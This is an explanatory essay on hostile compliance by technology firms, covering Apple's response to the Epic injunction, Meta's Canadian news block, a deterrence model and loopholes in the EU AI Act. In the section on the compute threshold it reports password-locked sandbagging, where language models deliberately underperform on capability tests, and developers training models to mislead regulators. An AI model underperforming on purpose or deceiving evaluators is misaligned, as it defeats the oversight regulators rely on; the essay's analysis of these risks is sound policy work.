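# Hostile compliance with regulation by technology firms: cases, detection, and what enforcement history suggests for AI laws

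## What hostile compliance is and which laws it concerns

Hostile compliance is when a firm arguably satisfies the wording of a rule while knowingly defeating its purpose. The press usually calls it malicious compliance. In 2021, for example, a US federal court ordered Apple to stop forbidding app developers to include links to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links in January 2024 but charged a 27% commission on purchases made through them, compared with its usual 30%. A developer who also had to pay a card processor saved little or nothing, so few had any reason to add a link.

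Technology firms have faced accusations of hostile compliance under data protection law and platform regulation. The same accusation now comes up for AI laws, which are so new that most of the evidence on how firms will treat them comes from the older laws.

Conduct is hostile compliance when three conditions all hold. First, it meets the wording of the rule, or a competent lawyer could seriously argue that it does. Second, it defeats the rule's purpose, leaving the people the rule was meant to help roughly where they would have been without it. Third, the firm knows this when it acts, or learns it later and continues anyway.

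An old British accounting trick shows all three. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' losses and debts in its own accounts, so that investors saw the whole group. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes the "orphan subsidiary" that companies built to avoid this. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. A therefore split B's shares into two equal classes, kept one and placed the other with its bank. Each appointed half the directors, so B met neither test. But A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, which let A run B while keeping B's debts out of its own accounts. Companies don't give directors unequal votes by accident, so the structure itself is decent evidence of knowledge.

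The word "arguably" is important because, as McBarnet points out, nobody can know whether such a scheme is lawful until a court has ruled on it, and often the claim stands only because nobody contests it. A firm that loses with a serious legal argument also tends to escape the sanctions and stigma of plain disobedience. Hostile compliance therefore includes conduct that a court later finds unlawful, provided the firm had a real argument for it at the time. If the argument was only ever a pretext, the conduct was a breach, though the difference between a real argument and a pretext is a matter of degree.

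Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use a similar test in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, a study of how firms might get around the EU's AI Act. They also require that conduct comply with the letter of the law and run contrary to its intent, but instead of knowledge they require that it be economically rational, for instance because it cuts compliance costs. An outsider can check this much more easily, using a cost estimate instead of the company's files. But the test is too broad, because a firm can profit from a reading of a rule that it honestly believes is correct.

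### Neighbouring kinds of conduct

A firm in open breach disobeys the law and has no serious argument that it complied. In a concealed breach, the firm hides its disobedience, as Volkswagen did with software that cut its diesel cars' emissions when it detected an official test. Hostile compliance mostly happens in public. Apple published its commission, so anyone could read the terms and calculate the cost.

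Doing the least that a rule requires is not hostile as long as the rule still achieves its purpose. A firm's attitude is weak evidence of hostile compliance, because a firm can attack a law in press releases and still implement it properly. McBarnet uses the term "capitulative compliance" for people who complain about a tax but pay it anyway, and the term fits such a firm too.

An honest mistake can leave users just as badly off as hostile compliance, but the firm does not know it. If a firm keeps its design after a regulator has explained why it does not work, the firm cannot easily claim ignorance.

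In *When Code Isn't Law*, an article about file-sharing software and copyright, Wu (2003) distinguishes mechanisms of change, chiefly lobbying, which target the law itself, from mechanisms of avoidance, which leave the law as it is and exploit the gap between its goals and its limits. Change usually requires collective action by a whole group, while avoidance requires a specific weakness in the law and somebody able to use it. Hostile compliance is avoidance in this sense, except that a firm with public terms is not hiding its conduct. Wu describes avoidance as lowering the probability of detection, whereas such a firm lowers the probability that a regulator can establish a breach.

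Finally, a firm can withdraw from a market. It gives up that business, and the rule no longer applies because the firm has stopped doing what the rule covers. Whether a firm has really withdrawn can be disputed, as it has been in Canada.

### The laws

Five laws come up often in this subject. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people rights over their personal data and limits what organisations may do with it. National data protection authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

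The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms, which the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", to open up to rivals and users. The Commission enforces the DMA and can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules on illegal content, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. The Commission supervises the largest platforms and search engines, national authorities supervise the rest, and fines can reach 6% of turnover.

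The EU AI Act of 2024, which applies in stages, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which include large language models. National authorities enforce most of the Act, and the Commission oversees the general-purpose models. The top fine is €35 million or 7% of global turnover, whichever is higher, but for providers of general-purpose models it is €15 million or 3%.

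California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report serious incidents. The state's attorney general enforces it, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

### Two hard cases

Canada's *Online News Act* (2023) is meant to make the digital news market fairer and to help sustain both the market and its news businesses. It covers a platform only if the platform makes news available to people in Canada and has a significant bargaining advantage over news businesses. Reproducing any portion of a news item counts as making it available, and so does facilitating access to it by any means. A covered platform can be required to bargain over payment unless it first obtains an exemption by reaching suitable deals with publishers.

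Google took the exemption after agreeing to pay Canadian outlets C$100 million. Meta instead blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada from August 2023, arguing that publishers post their links voluntarily and gain readers from them. According to Cartt's *CRTC continues to monitor steps taken by Meta platforms*, Meta told the regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), that it had taken steps to keep its platforms outside the Act's scope. Meta therefore knew what it was doing, but it is unclear whether its conduct meets the other two conditions.

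The law professor Michael Geist (2025) argues in *CRTC Says No Regulatory Action Planned Against Meta For Blocking News Links* that the law's wording always allowed Meta to comply by ending links, as an alternative to a payment deal or an arbitrated settlement that nobody used. The CRTC asked Meta in October 2024 how it was complying. In December 2025, the CRTC replied that its staff had noted Meta's measures and would continue monitoring. This was a decision to take no action for now, which is much weaker than a ruling.

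In March 2026, fifteen local television stations asked the CRTC to make Meta bargain under Canada's Online News Act. They argued that the Act still covers Meta, and submitted examples of posts containing screenshots, text and video clips of news. They said the amount of news doesn't matter because the Act has no volume threshold. Meta's lawyer had already replied that the company is not an operator as the Act defines the term and would take no further steps, according to CFJC Today's *Local TV stations ask regulator to force Meta to pay* (2026).

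Whether the block defeats the Act's purpose depends on how one reads that purpose. If the Act was meant to make platforms pay for the news they carry, a platform that carries none owes nothing. If it was meant to keep Canadian newsrooms solvent, the block made things worse, because outlets lost a channel to their readers and got no money. The first reading fits the text better, since the duty to bargain depends on making news available, and on that reading Meta withdrew from a market. But to the extent that news still circulates on Facebook through screenshots and Meta earns advertising money from the attention, the withdrawal is incomplete and the stations' case deserves consideration.

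Murray reported in *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains* (2026) that the block was still in place in early November 2026. Lifting it has become a matter for negotiation. A Meta policy director told Politico that month that the company hoped to restore news by the end of the year, very likely through trade talks between Canada and the United States. Heer read the remark as a pressure tactic in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (2026). Politico also reported that Meta and Canada had come close to a deal before the trade talks collapsed in August. Meta would have lifted the block, pursued commercial agreements with publishers and funded two positions at a journalism collective in return for an exemption. The culture minister would say only that the discussions were confidential, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says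 discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026). Unifor, a large Canadian union, wrote to the minister on 2 December to oppose any such exemption (*Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026).

Facebook set a precedent in Australia in 2021, when it blocked news and then restored it after the government amended its bargaining code (GZERO Media, *Meta makes good on news blackout threat*). When a firm withdraws a service but expects to restore it once it gets better terms, the withdrawal is close to lobbying.

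Features withheld from EU users raise a similar problem. Euronews' *The EU’s Digital Markets Act* (2026) took the view that by June 2026 a delay to Apple's new AI version of Siri had turned the DMA into a consumer issue. Apple has blamed earlier delays on the DMA's duty to make its features work with rivals' products. But the DMA does not oblige a gatekeeper to launch anything, and a feature that nobody in the EU has gives Apple no edge over rivals there. Users lose out, but the aim of open markets is not defeated, so a plain delay fails the second condition. A firm would meet that condition if it pulled a feature that rivals were already entitled to connect to and replaced it with a near copy that the duty did not cover. Some delays may also be meant to make the law unpopular, which again is closer to lobbying, and from outside they look the same as delays caused by slow engineering.

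### What scholars call it

McBarnet's term "creative compliance" is the closest to hostile compliance. It covers finding ways to satisfy the letter of the law while undermining the policy behind it, and it requires seeing law as "a material to be worked on". The two differ mostly in method. McBarnet's examples come from lawyers and accountants who repackage transactions, whereas a technology firm more often uses prices and the design of its screens.

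The word "avoision", a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion", goes back at least to Ilersic's collection of articles *Tax avoision* (1979). In *Ill-Gotten Gains* (1996), the legal scholar Leo Katz used it for conduct that falls between lawfully avoiding a rule and unlawfully evading it. The term applies to conduct of doubtful legality, regardless of how far that conduct defeats the rule's purpose.

The term symbolic compliance is associated with the sociologist Lauren Edelman, whose book *Working Law* (2016) deals with American employers and civil rights law. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) summarises the finding that organisations adopt practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it, and that these practices then reshape what judges accept as compliance. Symbolic compliance does not require intent. An employer can sincerely set up a complaints office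 and still meet the first two conditions, so the idea is broader than hostile compliance and in some ways more worrying.

*Compliant Subversion* (Hutt, 2017) instead starts with deliberate attempts to make court-made protections unworkable while complying on the surface. Its examples include activists against the death penalty as well as police officers who work around the duty to warn suspects of their rights, so the tactic is not limited to the powerful.

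The definition does not settle whether one case from work on AI and privacy counts as hostile compliance. *You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) examines techniques that let companies compute on data without seeing it in readable form. In 2018 Mastercard sold Google customer data so that Google could learn how its advertisements affected purchases in shops, and encryption kept each company from viewing the other's identifiable records. Most duties in data protection law apply to personal data, so the companies could present the deal as outside the law while Google learned more about what people bought. The paper criticizes laws that make nearly everything depend on whether data identifies someone, rather than the encryption itself. Whether the deal defeated the purpose of those laws depends on whether they exist to keep data secret or to limit tracking. The technique also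 gives real protection against leaks, so its use is weak evidence of what the companies intended.

### The objection to the label

Firms and their lawyers object that the label presumes a bad intent nobody has shown and a purpose nobody agreed on. Laws are compromises, and Yew and colleagues' study of avoision describes the AI Act as having had two aims since the Commission first proposed a framework in 2018, to promote innovation and to protect safety and rights. The Act's exemptions for open-source and research work are meant to promote innovation, so a firm that arranges its affairs to fit one may be doing what some legislators hoped for. Firms are also entitled to rely on the text. Clients pay lawyers in large part to read it closely, and if regulators enforced only the spirit of a rule, nobody could be sure what it allowed. Snell, in *Apple’s approach to EU regulations means the drama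 won’t end soon*, doubts that "malicious compliance" describes Apple's response to the DMA and finds it more like the incremental way the company updates its products.

Much of this objection is right, and people do use the label too freely. The objection is a reason not to use the label to judge a firm's character, but a much weaker reason not to ask whether each condition holds. The relevant purpose is that of the particular provision, which is usually narrower and less disputed than the purpose of a whole statute. For example, a rule that lets developers tell users about other prices exists so that users hear about them. If legislators wrote an exemption knowing what firms would do with it, a firm that uses it that way does not defeat the provision's purpose. As for the text, *Good Faith and Law Evasion* calls it an oversimplification to assume that respect for legality requires narrow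 prohibitions that unavoidably permit evasion.

Each condition has its own kind of evidence. Regulators' case files and court rulings record what a firm argued about the wording and how far the argument succeeded. Outside tests of a service can help show whether a design defeated the law's purpose. Take-up figures can too, although low take-up can also mean that few people wanted what was offered. The best evidence of knowledge is internal documents and staff testimony, followed by letters in which a regulator told the firm that its design was not working. Statistics on fines and delays cannot settle any single case, but they help show whether firms in general have reason to attempt hostile compliance. Knowledge is the condition most likely to remain unresolved, because internal documents seldom become public except through litigation, leaks or an official investigation. Without them, an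 outsider may be able to show that a design met the wording and defeated the purpose, but still only suspect that the firm knew this.

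## When hostile compliance pays, and where the text of AI laws leaves room for it

Even without a firm's internal documents, an outsider can estimate whether hostile compliance would have been profitable, and regulators can use the estimate to decide where to look.

The usual starting point is an economic theory of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources in other ways. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences, so applying it to companies takes only a small extension.

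### A simple model

Suppose a rule threatens part of a firm's income, and the firm finds a way to comply that keeps the income. Let g be the extra profit per month compared with complying properly. A regulator or court stops the conduct after T months, so the firm gains gT in total. With probability p it must also pay a fine F. It therefore ends up with gT − F with probability p, and with gT otherwise, which averages out at gT − pF. The conduct pays when

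gT > pF.

In an invented example, a firm gains €50 million a month from hostile compliance for 24 months and has a 60% chance of a €500 million fine. The total gain is €1,200 million and the expected fine is €300 million, so the firm comes out €900 million ahead on average. To deter it, the fine would have to reach €2 billion, which is the total gain divided by the probability of the fine (gT/p).

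Even a certain fine of €500 million would be far less than the €1,200 million gain. Stopping the conduct after six months would cut the gain to €300 million, which equals the expected fine. In this example, finishing the case 18 months sooner would remove the expected profit, as would quadrupling the fine.

Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction affects offending more than the size of the punishment does. In the formula above, doubling either has the same effect, since only their product matters. But raising p usually costs public money, because the regulator needs more staff, while raising the fine costs the public very little. This favours very large fines, but the law limits them in two ways. EU law requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive, and whenever p is below 1, the fine needed to deter is larger than the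 profit the firm made. Statutes also set ceilings. Under the AI Act's 3% ceiling for general-purpose models, only a firm with a turnover of about €67 billion or more could receive a €2 billion fine.

### Why hostile compliance can beat open refusal

The same firm could simply refuse to obey. The figures for refusal in this table are invented too.

| | Hostile compliance | Open refusal |
|---|---|---|
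| Months until the regulator stops it (T) | 24 | 6 |
| Total gain (gT) | €1,200m | €300m |
| Chance of a fine (p) | 60% | 95% |
| Fine (F) | €500m | €800m |
| Expected fine (pF) | €300m | €760m |
| Expected result | +€900m | −€460m |

T is longer for hostile compliance because the regulator has more to prove. When a firm refuses to comply, the regulator only has to show that the firm did nothing. With hostile compliance, it has to study the design, wait for figures on how many people use it, and hear the firm's explanation. If the regulator then objects, the firm can change one term, and the regulator has to repeat much of that work.

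Procedure also leaves room for hostile compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, requires the AI Office (the part of the Commission that oversees some AI systems directly) to send a firm its preliminary findings before ruling. It also allows the office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the firm and close the case in return for binding commitments. These steps protect firms from bad decisions and sometimes bring a quicker remedy, but a firm can also use each of them to gain time.

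The chance of a fine falls because a court might accept the firm's reading of the wording. Any fine also tends to be lower because the firm can plead good faith. Under the AI Act, authorities must consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they set a fine. They can also consider the firm's profit from the breach, which would help bring F closer to gT if they could measure that profit.

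A periodic penalty works differently, because it falls due for each day or week that a breach continues. Once an order is in place, each further month of disobedience earns the firm g, so it has a reason to stop only if that month's penalty is greater than g. In the example, g is about €1.6 million a day, so the firm would still profit from continuing if the penalty were €1 million a day. Even a large enough penalty doesn't remove the earlier profit, since it normally runs only from a date set in the regulator's decision.

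The July 2026 amendments let the AI Office impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a firm's average daily income or turnover. A penalty at that ceiling, measured by turnover, exceeds g unless the conduct earns the firm more than 5% of its turnover, which very few single design choices would do. The power applies to the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside the largest platforms and search engines. It does not cover general-purpose models as such.

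### What the model leaves out

Legal fees reduce the gain, but even a very expensive legal team makes little difference to a firm earning €50 million a month from its conduct. The AI Office can now also charge a firm in breach the full cost of investigating it, but this too would be small. Reputation can matter more if customers are able to leave. Many of these rules exist because customers or business users cannot easily leave, so reputation is probably a weak restraint in the cases that matter most.

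Personal liability could change the result a great deal, because the manager who approves a design gets at best a bonus, not gT, and would weigh that bonus against a personal fine or a prison sentence. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats the choice between fines and imprisonment as a basic question of enforcement. The AI Act's fines fall mainly on companies.

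The model also treats each case separately. A firm that concedes in one country may have to concede in others, so the profit from a single market can understate how much it could lose by conceding.

Finally, a firm acts on its own estimates of p, T and F, which may be badly wrong, for instance because its lawyers are overconfident. It can therefore lose money on deliberate conduct, and it can also profit from an honest mistake.

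### Precise rules and broad standards

A firm's room for hostile compliance depends partly on how legislators write the law. If a law requires a warning in 12-point type, a firm can print it in pale grey at the bottom of a long page with almost no risk of a fine. If the law instead requires a "clear and prominent" warning, the grey text is probably unlawful. But an honest firm cannot be sure what it has to do, and may overspend on compliance or drop a useful product.

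A broad standard raises p for literal compliance that a precise rule would allow, but it also lengthens T and lowers F. T grows because regulators and firms argue over what "prominent" means, and F falls because a firm that loses can say that nobody knew the answer. Regulators also tend to publish guidance on what a standard means, and firms can read that guidance as literally as they would a rule.

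Legislators can combine the two. The July 2026 amendments state that AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, with no bearing on safety, is not a "safety component" of a product. Being a safety component is one of the main ways a system falls into the Act's high-risk category, so on its own this provision would encourage manufacturers to describe everything as optimisation. The paragraph after it therefore provides that a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the manufacturer calls it. An anti-circumvention clause is a more general safeguard of the same kind.

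### Applying this to the EU AI Act

In their study of avoision, Yew and colleagues identify places in the AI Act where empty compliance would be possible. They require each strategy to make economic sense for the firm, which is roughly the inequality above. They sort the strategies by the stage at which the firm avoids or reduces its duties. It can stay outside the Act's scope, fit itself into an exemption, or accept that the Act applies and aim for a category with lighter duties.

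These strategies are hypotheses. The 2025 study acknowledged that there was little documentation of avoision under the Act, and it argued largely by analogy with other laws. Evidence on high-risk systems will take longer, because the July 2026 amendments postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 for uses such as education, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The study cites estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and can add up to 17% to development costs, which gives a rough idea of what a firm could save through hostile compliance. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. If the fine were €15 million, saving €400,000 would be worthwhile only if the chance of being fined were below about 2.7%. So a large developer's main motive is probably not to save on compliance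 costs. Launching several months earlier, or keeping test results private, could be worth far more.

For small firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. A company with a turnover of €10 million risks a fine of at most €300,000, which is less than the highest estimate of compliance costs, so evasion could pay even if the regulator were certain to fine it. The July 2026 amendments extended this lower ceiling to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. But authorities can also order a product off the market, which is probably the bigger threat to a small company.

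### Staying outside the Act's scope

Most of the Act applies only to AI systems and general-purpose models with a link to the EU market. The Act defines an AI system as a system that runs on machines, operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could add a human layer, so that the system only advises staff who are free to ignore it, and then argue that the system has no real autonomy and so is not an AI system. People tend to rely too much on such advice, so the system's errors and biases would still reach the public. The legal argument looks weak, however, because the definition lists recommendations among an AI system's outputs, and people can ignore any recommendation.

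A firm could more plausibly avoid the Act by putting ordinary software between its AI and its customers. The Act's preamble excludes simple traditional software and systems that only follow rules written by people. A firm could use AI once to label a large dataset, then let customers search the labels with a conventional keyword search. The search software would contain no AI, but any mistakes the AI made would still be in the labels.

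In the study's fullest example of escaping the Act's scope, a company runs several AI models outside the EU that label the speech, images and sound in a video. A rule-based program, also outside the EU, merges these labels into a single tag. Only the tag enters the EU, where people use it to search for videos. The Act covers foreign providers if their system's output is used in the EU, but the company would argue that people there use the rule-based program's output, not the AI models'. An authority could reply that the tag is only the AI models' output in a shorter form, and that the preamble mentions output intended for use in the EU precisely to prevent circumvention.

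The authority seems to have the stronger argument, though no court has ruled. Its case would be harder to make if a person outside the EU read the AI's output and then made a decision about somebody in the EU, because the decision would be partly that person's own. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July amendments changed neither the definition of an AI system nor the provision on foreign output.

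Seed producers made this kind of move when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms. They used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that fell outside the definition. Arguments about location do not always work, though. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because the conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, emphasizing that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

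### Using the exemptions

The Act does not apply to AI that a firm develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The scope of this exemption is already disputed. Yew and colleagues imagine a firm that moves commercial work into its research division, publishes little of it, patents the results, and hires researchers who would otherwise have worked for start-ups. Once competitors have fallen behind, the firm gives up the exemption and sells the product. They compare this with Japan's use of a research exemption from international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

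This strategy probably gains less than it seems to. The Act separately excludes research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market, so most firms would not need the research exemption at that stage. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a firm that wanted to try a system on the public would have more reason to call the trial scientific research, but it would still have to defend the claim that research was the sole purpose.

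A more plausible problem is that research material leaks into products. The same teams often do both research and product work, and companies find it hard to trace where their data came from. A firm could move work into research knowing that some of the data or models will end up in something it sells, and deliberately avoid checking. Such a firm would meet the knowledge condition for hostile compliance, but an outsider would struggle to prove it.

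The study's clearest case is what it calls "open-washing", which exploits the exemptions for open-source AI. A developer that openly releases a general-purpose model does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. A developer could claim the exemption but withhold important material, restrict the licence or release a model that hardly anyone else can afford to run, and so do little for innovation.

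These variants differ in legal standing. A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and its developer publishes its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information on its architecture and use. Claiming the exemption with a licence that forbids modification would therefore be a plain breach, but a model that needs hardware only a few companies own could qualify. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developers of the most capable models cannot use it.

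The July 2026 amendments clarify a further exemption for products already on sale. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new duties apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, one lawfully sold unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A manufacturer could therefore sell a single unit just before the deadline and go on selling that design for years, so T in the model would have no fixed end.

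Legislators chose this rule knowingly, to give firms time, so ordinary use of it is not hostile. Selling a single unit just to beat the date would come much closer to hostile compliance. The strategy also constrains the firm, which would lose the protection if it significantly improved its product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Choosing a lighter category

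Education is one of the Act's high-risk areas. Yew and colleagues describe a company that wants to sell AI to schools and presents it as a general-purpose model with education as one of many uses. Schools would get much the same product with fewer legal safeguards. The Act makes this harder because a system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's advertising and sales material. A company that markets its product to schools would find it difficult to deny that the product was meant for them.

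A company can instead forbid the high-risk use but do nothing when customers ignore the ban. A customer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider. The July 2026 amendments specify how the original developer must then help, for example by handing over documentation and explaining known failures, and they add fines for developers who do not. But they keep an exemption for developers who have clearly specified that their system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Because the duty to help is now heavier, developers gain more from putting that sentence in their terms of use. Whether including it is hostile depends on whether the developer knows that customers routinely disregard it.

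Firms have tried to pass on legal responsibility before. Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Microsoft has argued that schools are the controllers of their students' data and that the schools must inform the students. In *You Still See Me*, Yew and colleagues describe a technical way to achieve the same result. A company can train a model on users' own devices, or on data that stays encrypted, and it may then be unclear whether anyone was responsible for the processing.

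The study of avoision also suggests that a customer could adapt a system by rewriting its prompts instead of retraining it, and then deny having made a "substantial modification", which would give the customer a provider's duties. The Act's definition gives this argument little support, because it covers any unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, whatever the technique.

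Providers can also judge for themselves whether a system used in a high-risk area counts as high-risk. It does not if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. A firm could therefore add a human layer and present its system as mere preparation for a human decision. Adding that layer would help the firm more here than in an argument about the definition of AI. However, a system in these areas that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

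Providers that use this exception must register the system in an EU database. Before July 2026, the Act would also have required them to enter a short summary of their reasons. The amendments removed the summary to reduce paperwork, and providers now state only which condition they rely on. They must still document their full assessment and give it to the authorities on request. But journalists and researchers will not be able to check the reasoning, so weak cases are probably less likely to be caught.

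### The compute threshold

Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties of any model developers under the Act. They must test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The July amendments did not change this threshold.

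A developer can easily plan a model to stay just below a precise threshold, such as 10²⁵ training operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (a number the model learns) and each token (a fragment of training text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below the threshold. Trained on 17 trillion tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold, though it would be almost equally capable.

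Yew and colleagues point to other ways of staying below the threshold. A developer can train a large model and then use its outputs to teach a smaller one. This method, known as distillation, can produce a model nearly as good with much less computation. The Act's preamble counts the computation spent on generating such training data, but it does not mention the computation used to train the large model. A developer could also spread training across many separate devices, which makes the total hard to measure and gives the developer an excuse for not knowing that it had crossed the threshold.

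A model below the threshold can still belong in the group if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, because the threshold only creates a presumption. The Commission can put a model there on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The threshold determines who has to make the case. The developer of a model above it must notify the Commission within two weeks and can avoid the classification only by showing that the model is an exception, whereas the Commission has to notice a model below it and gather evidence. Gaming the threshold therefore mostly delays classification, which may be all a developer wants when models go out of date within months.

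Because capability tests are the backstop, developers also have a reason to influence the results. They could choose benchmarks on which their model looks unimpressive. They could also train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The study cites an experiment in which language models underperformed on a test unless the prompt contained a password, and compares the method to Volkswagen's emissions software. The comparison is apt, but it suggests that sandbagging does not belong in the taxonomy, because a developer that rigged its model to deceive a regulator would be concealing a breach and could not seriously argue that it had complied. Choosing benchmarks selectively is closer to hostile compliance, at least where the developer publishes which ones it used.

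### What the study recommends

Yew and colleagues want legislators or technical standards to make clear that adding a layer of human review or ordinary software does not take a system outside the Act's scope. For the exemptions, they want standards to specify what a developer must release to count as open source. For the categories, they recommend risk assessments by independent third parties, better guidance on benchmarks, and an agreed way to count computation when training is spread across many devices. They accept that some loopholes are unavoidable in written law, and that some lead to useful innovation.

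Most of these proposals would weaken the firm's argument about the wording, and so raise p. Independent assessment would probably do the most, because it takes the decision about category away from the company that profits from it. The July 2026 amendments did little of this, keeping self-assessment but shortening the public record of it. The study also relies heavily on technical standards, which are late. The European Union gave their delay as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

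## What firms' internal documents and staff reveal

The fullest public record of a technology firm planning its response to a legal order comes from *Epic v. Apple*, the case that led to Apple's 27% commission on outside purchases. In April 2025 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, held Apple in civil contempt for disobeying her order. In her ruling, she reconstructs meeting by meeting how Apple's executives designed their response. Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its 2026 request for Supreme Court review, reprints the ruling in full.

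### The 2021 injunction

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020. Apple took up to 30% of the price of digital goods bought in iPhone apps and forbade developers to direct users to other ways of paying. After a trial in May 2021, the judge rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims but found this anti-steering rule unfair under California law. She also found that the 30% rate had apparently given Apple higher margins than competition would allow, and that Apple had never tied the rate to the value of its technology.

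Her one-page injunction barred Apple from prohibiting developers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that direct customers to other ways of paying. It didn't mention commissions, which Apple had never charged on purchases outside an app. The 180-page decision issued with it gave its purpose as increasing competition, transparency and consumer choice. An appeals court suspended the injunction in December 2021 and upheld it in April 2023. It took effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

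### Two proposals and a choice to combine them

Apple's staff discussed a commission at a meeting within three days of the injunction. The meeting was mainly about Korea, which already required Apple to allow outside payments, but someone wrote in the notes, "charging for commission - is it fine to do?!" Work stopped while the injunction was suspended and resumed in 2023 under the code name Wisconsin.

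On 18 May 2023, Apple staff presented two ways to comply. Both concerned link-outs, meaning purchases a user makes on a developer's website after following a link in the app. Under Proposal 1, Apple would charge no commission but would restrict the links' placement and appearance. Under Proposal 2, Apple would charge a 27% commission and let developers put links anywhere, including on the page where users choose what to buy.

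Apple's staff forecast very different losses under the two proposals. Under Proposal 1, which allowed commission-free links, they expected most large developers, and potentially many smaller ones, to offer them. If 10% to 25% of customers used the links, Apple would lose between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars in revenue. With a 27% commission, staff thought only the largest developers might be interested, and they estimated a loss in the tens of millions. Staff also listed competitive pressure on Apple's own payment system as a risk of Proposal 1. Carson Oliver, a senior App Store manager, testified that commission-free links would have created this pressure and acknowledged that doing so was one of the injunction's goals.

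Staff initially treated the commission and the restrictions as alternatives. According to notes from a meeting on 1 June 2023, Apple would have to offer developers better placement if it charged a commission, and would need to "lock it down" to a plain link if it didn't. But on 5 July Apple chose both the 27% commission and the tight restrictions. Luca Maestri, the chief financial officer, wanted the commission, while Phil Schiller, a senior executive who had long worked on the App Store, opposed it. Tim Cook, the chief executive, sided with Maestri.

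Schiller and Oliver testified that they did not remember anyone linking the commission to the restrictions, but the judge did not accept this. The notes describe the restrictions as a way to limit lost revenue if Apple charged no commission. Deciding to charge 27% removed most of that reason, so Apple's decision to keep the restrictions as well is some of the strongest evidence against it. Either burden alone could have an innocent explanation, since a commission pays for Apple's technology and restrictions might protect users.

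Apple also had good reason to expect that hardly any developers would use the links. Staff wrote in June 2023 that a commission three percentage points below the usual rate would bring "very little developer adoption of link-out". A chart for a meeting with Cook showed no revenue loss from discounts of three or five points, and a note explained that switching might not be economically viable for developers. The dating company Bumble had told Apple in May that payment processing cost it more than three points, and Apple's own estimates from February suggested the same. Similar Apple programmes in the Netherlands and Korea had attracted one developer between them by October 2022.

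The forecast was accurate. By May 2024, only 34 of the App Store's roughly 136,000 developers had applied to use links, and 17 of those had never offered in-app purchases.

### The arithmetic of a $10 sale

The published ruling blacks out Apple's estimates of what developers pay for outside payment services. This example assumes 5% of the sale price.

| A $10 sale | Apple's commission | Outside payment costs | Developer keeps |
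|---|---|---|---|
| In-app purchase at 30% | $3.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |
| Link-out at 27% | $2.70 | $0.50 | $6.80 |
| Link-out with no commission | $0.00 | $0.50 | $9.50 |

At a 27% commission, the developer loses 20 cents by using the link, even if every customer who follows it buys. It can't afford to attract customers with a lower price either, because if it charged $9 on its website, it would keep only $6.12. Without a commission, it would keep $8.55 of that $9, and both it and the customer would be better off than with a purchase inside the app.

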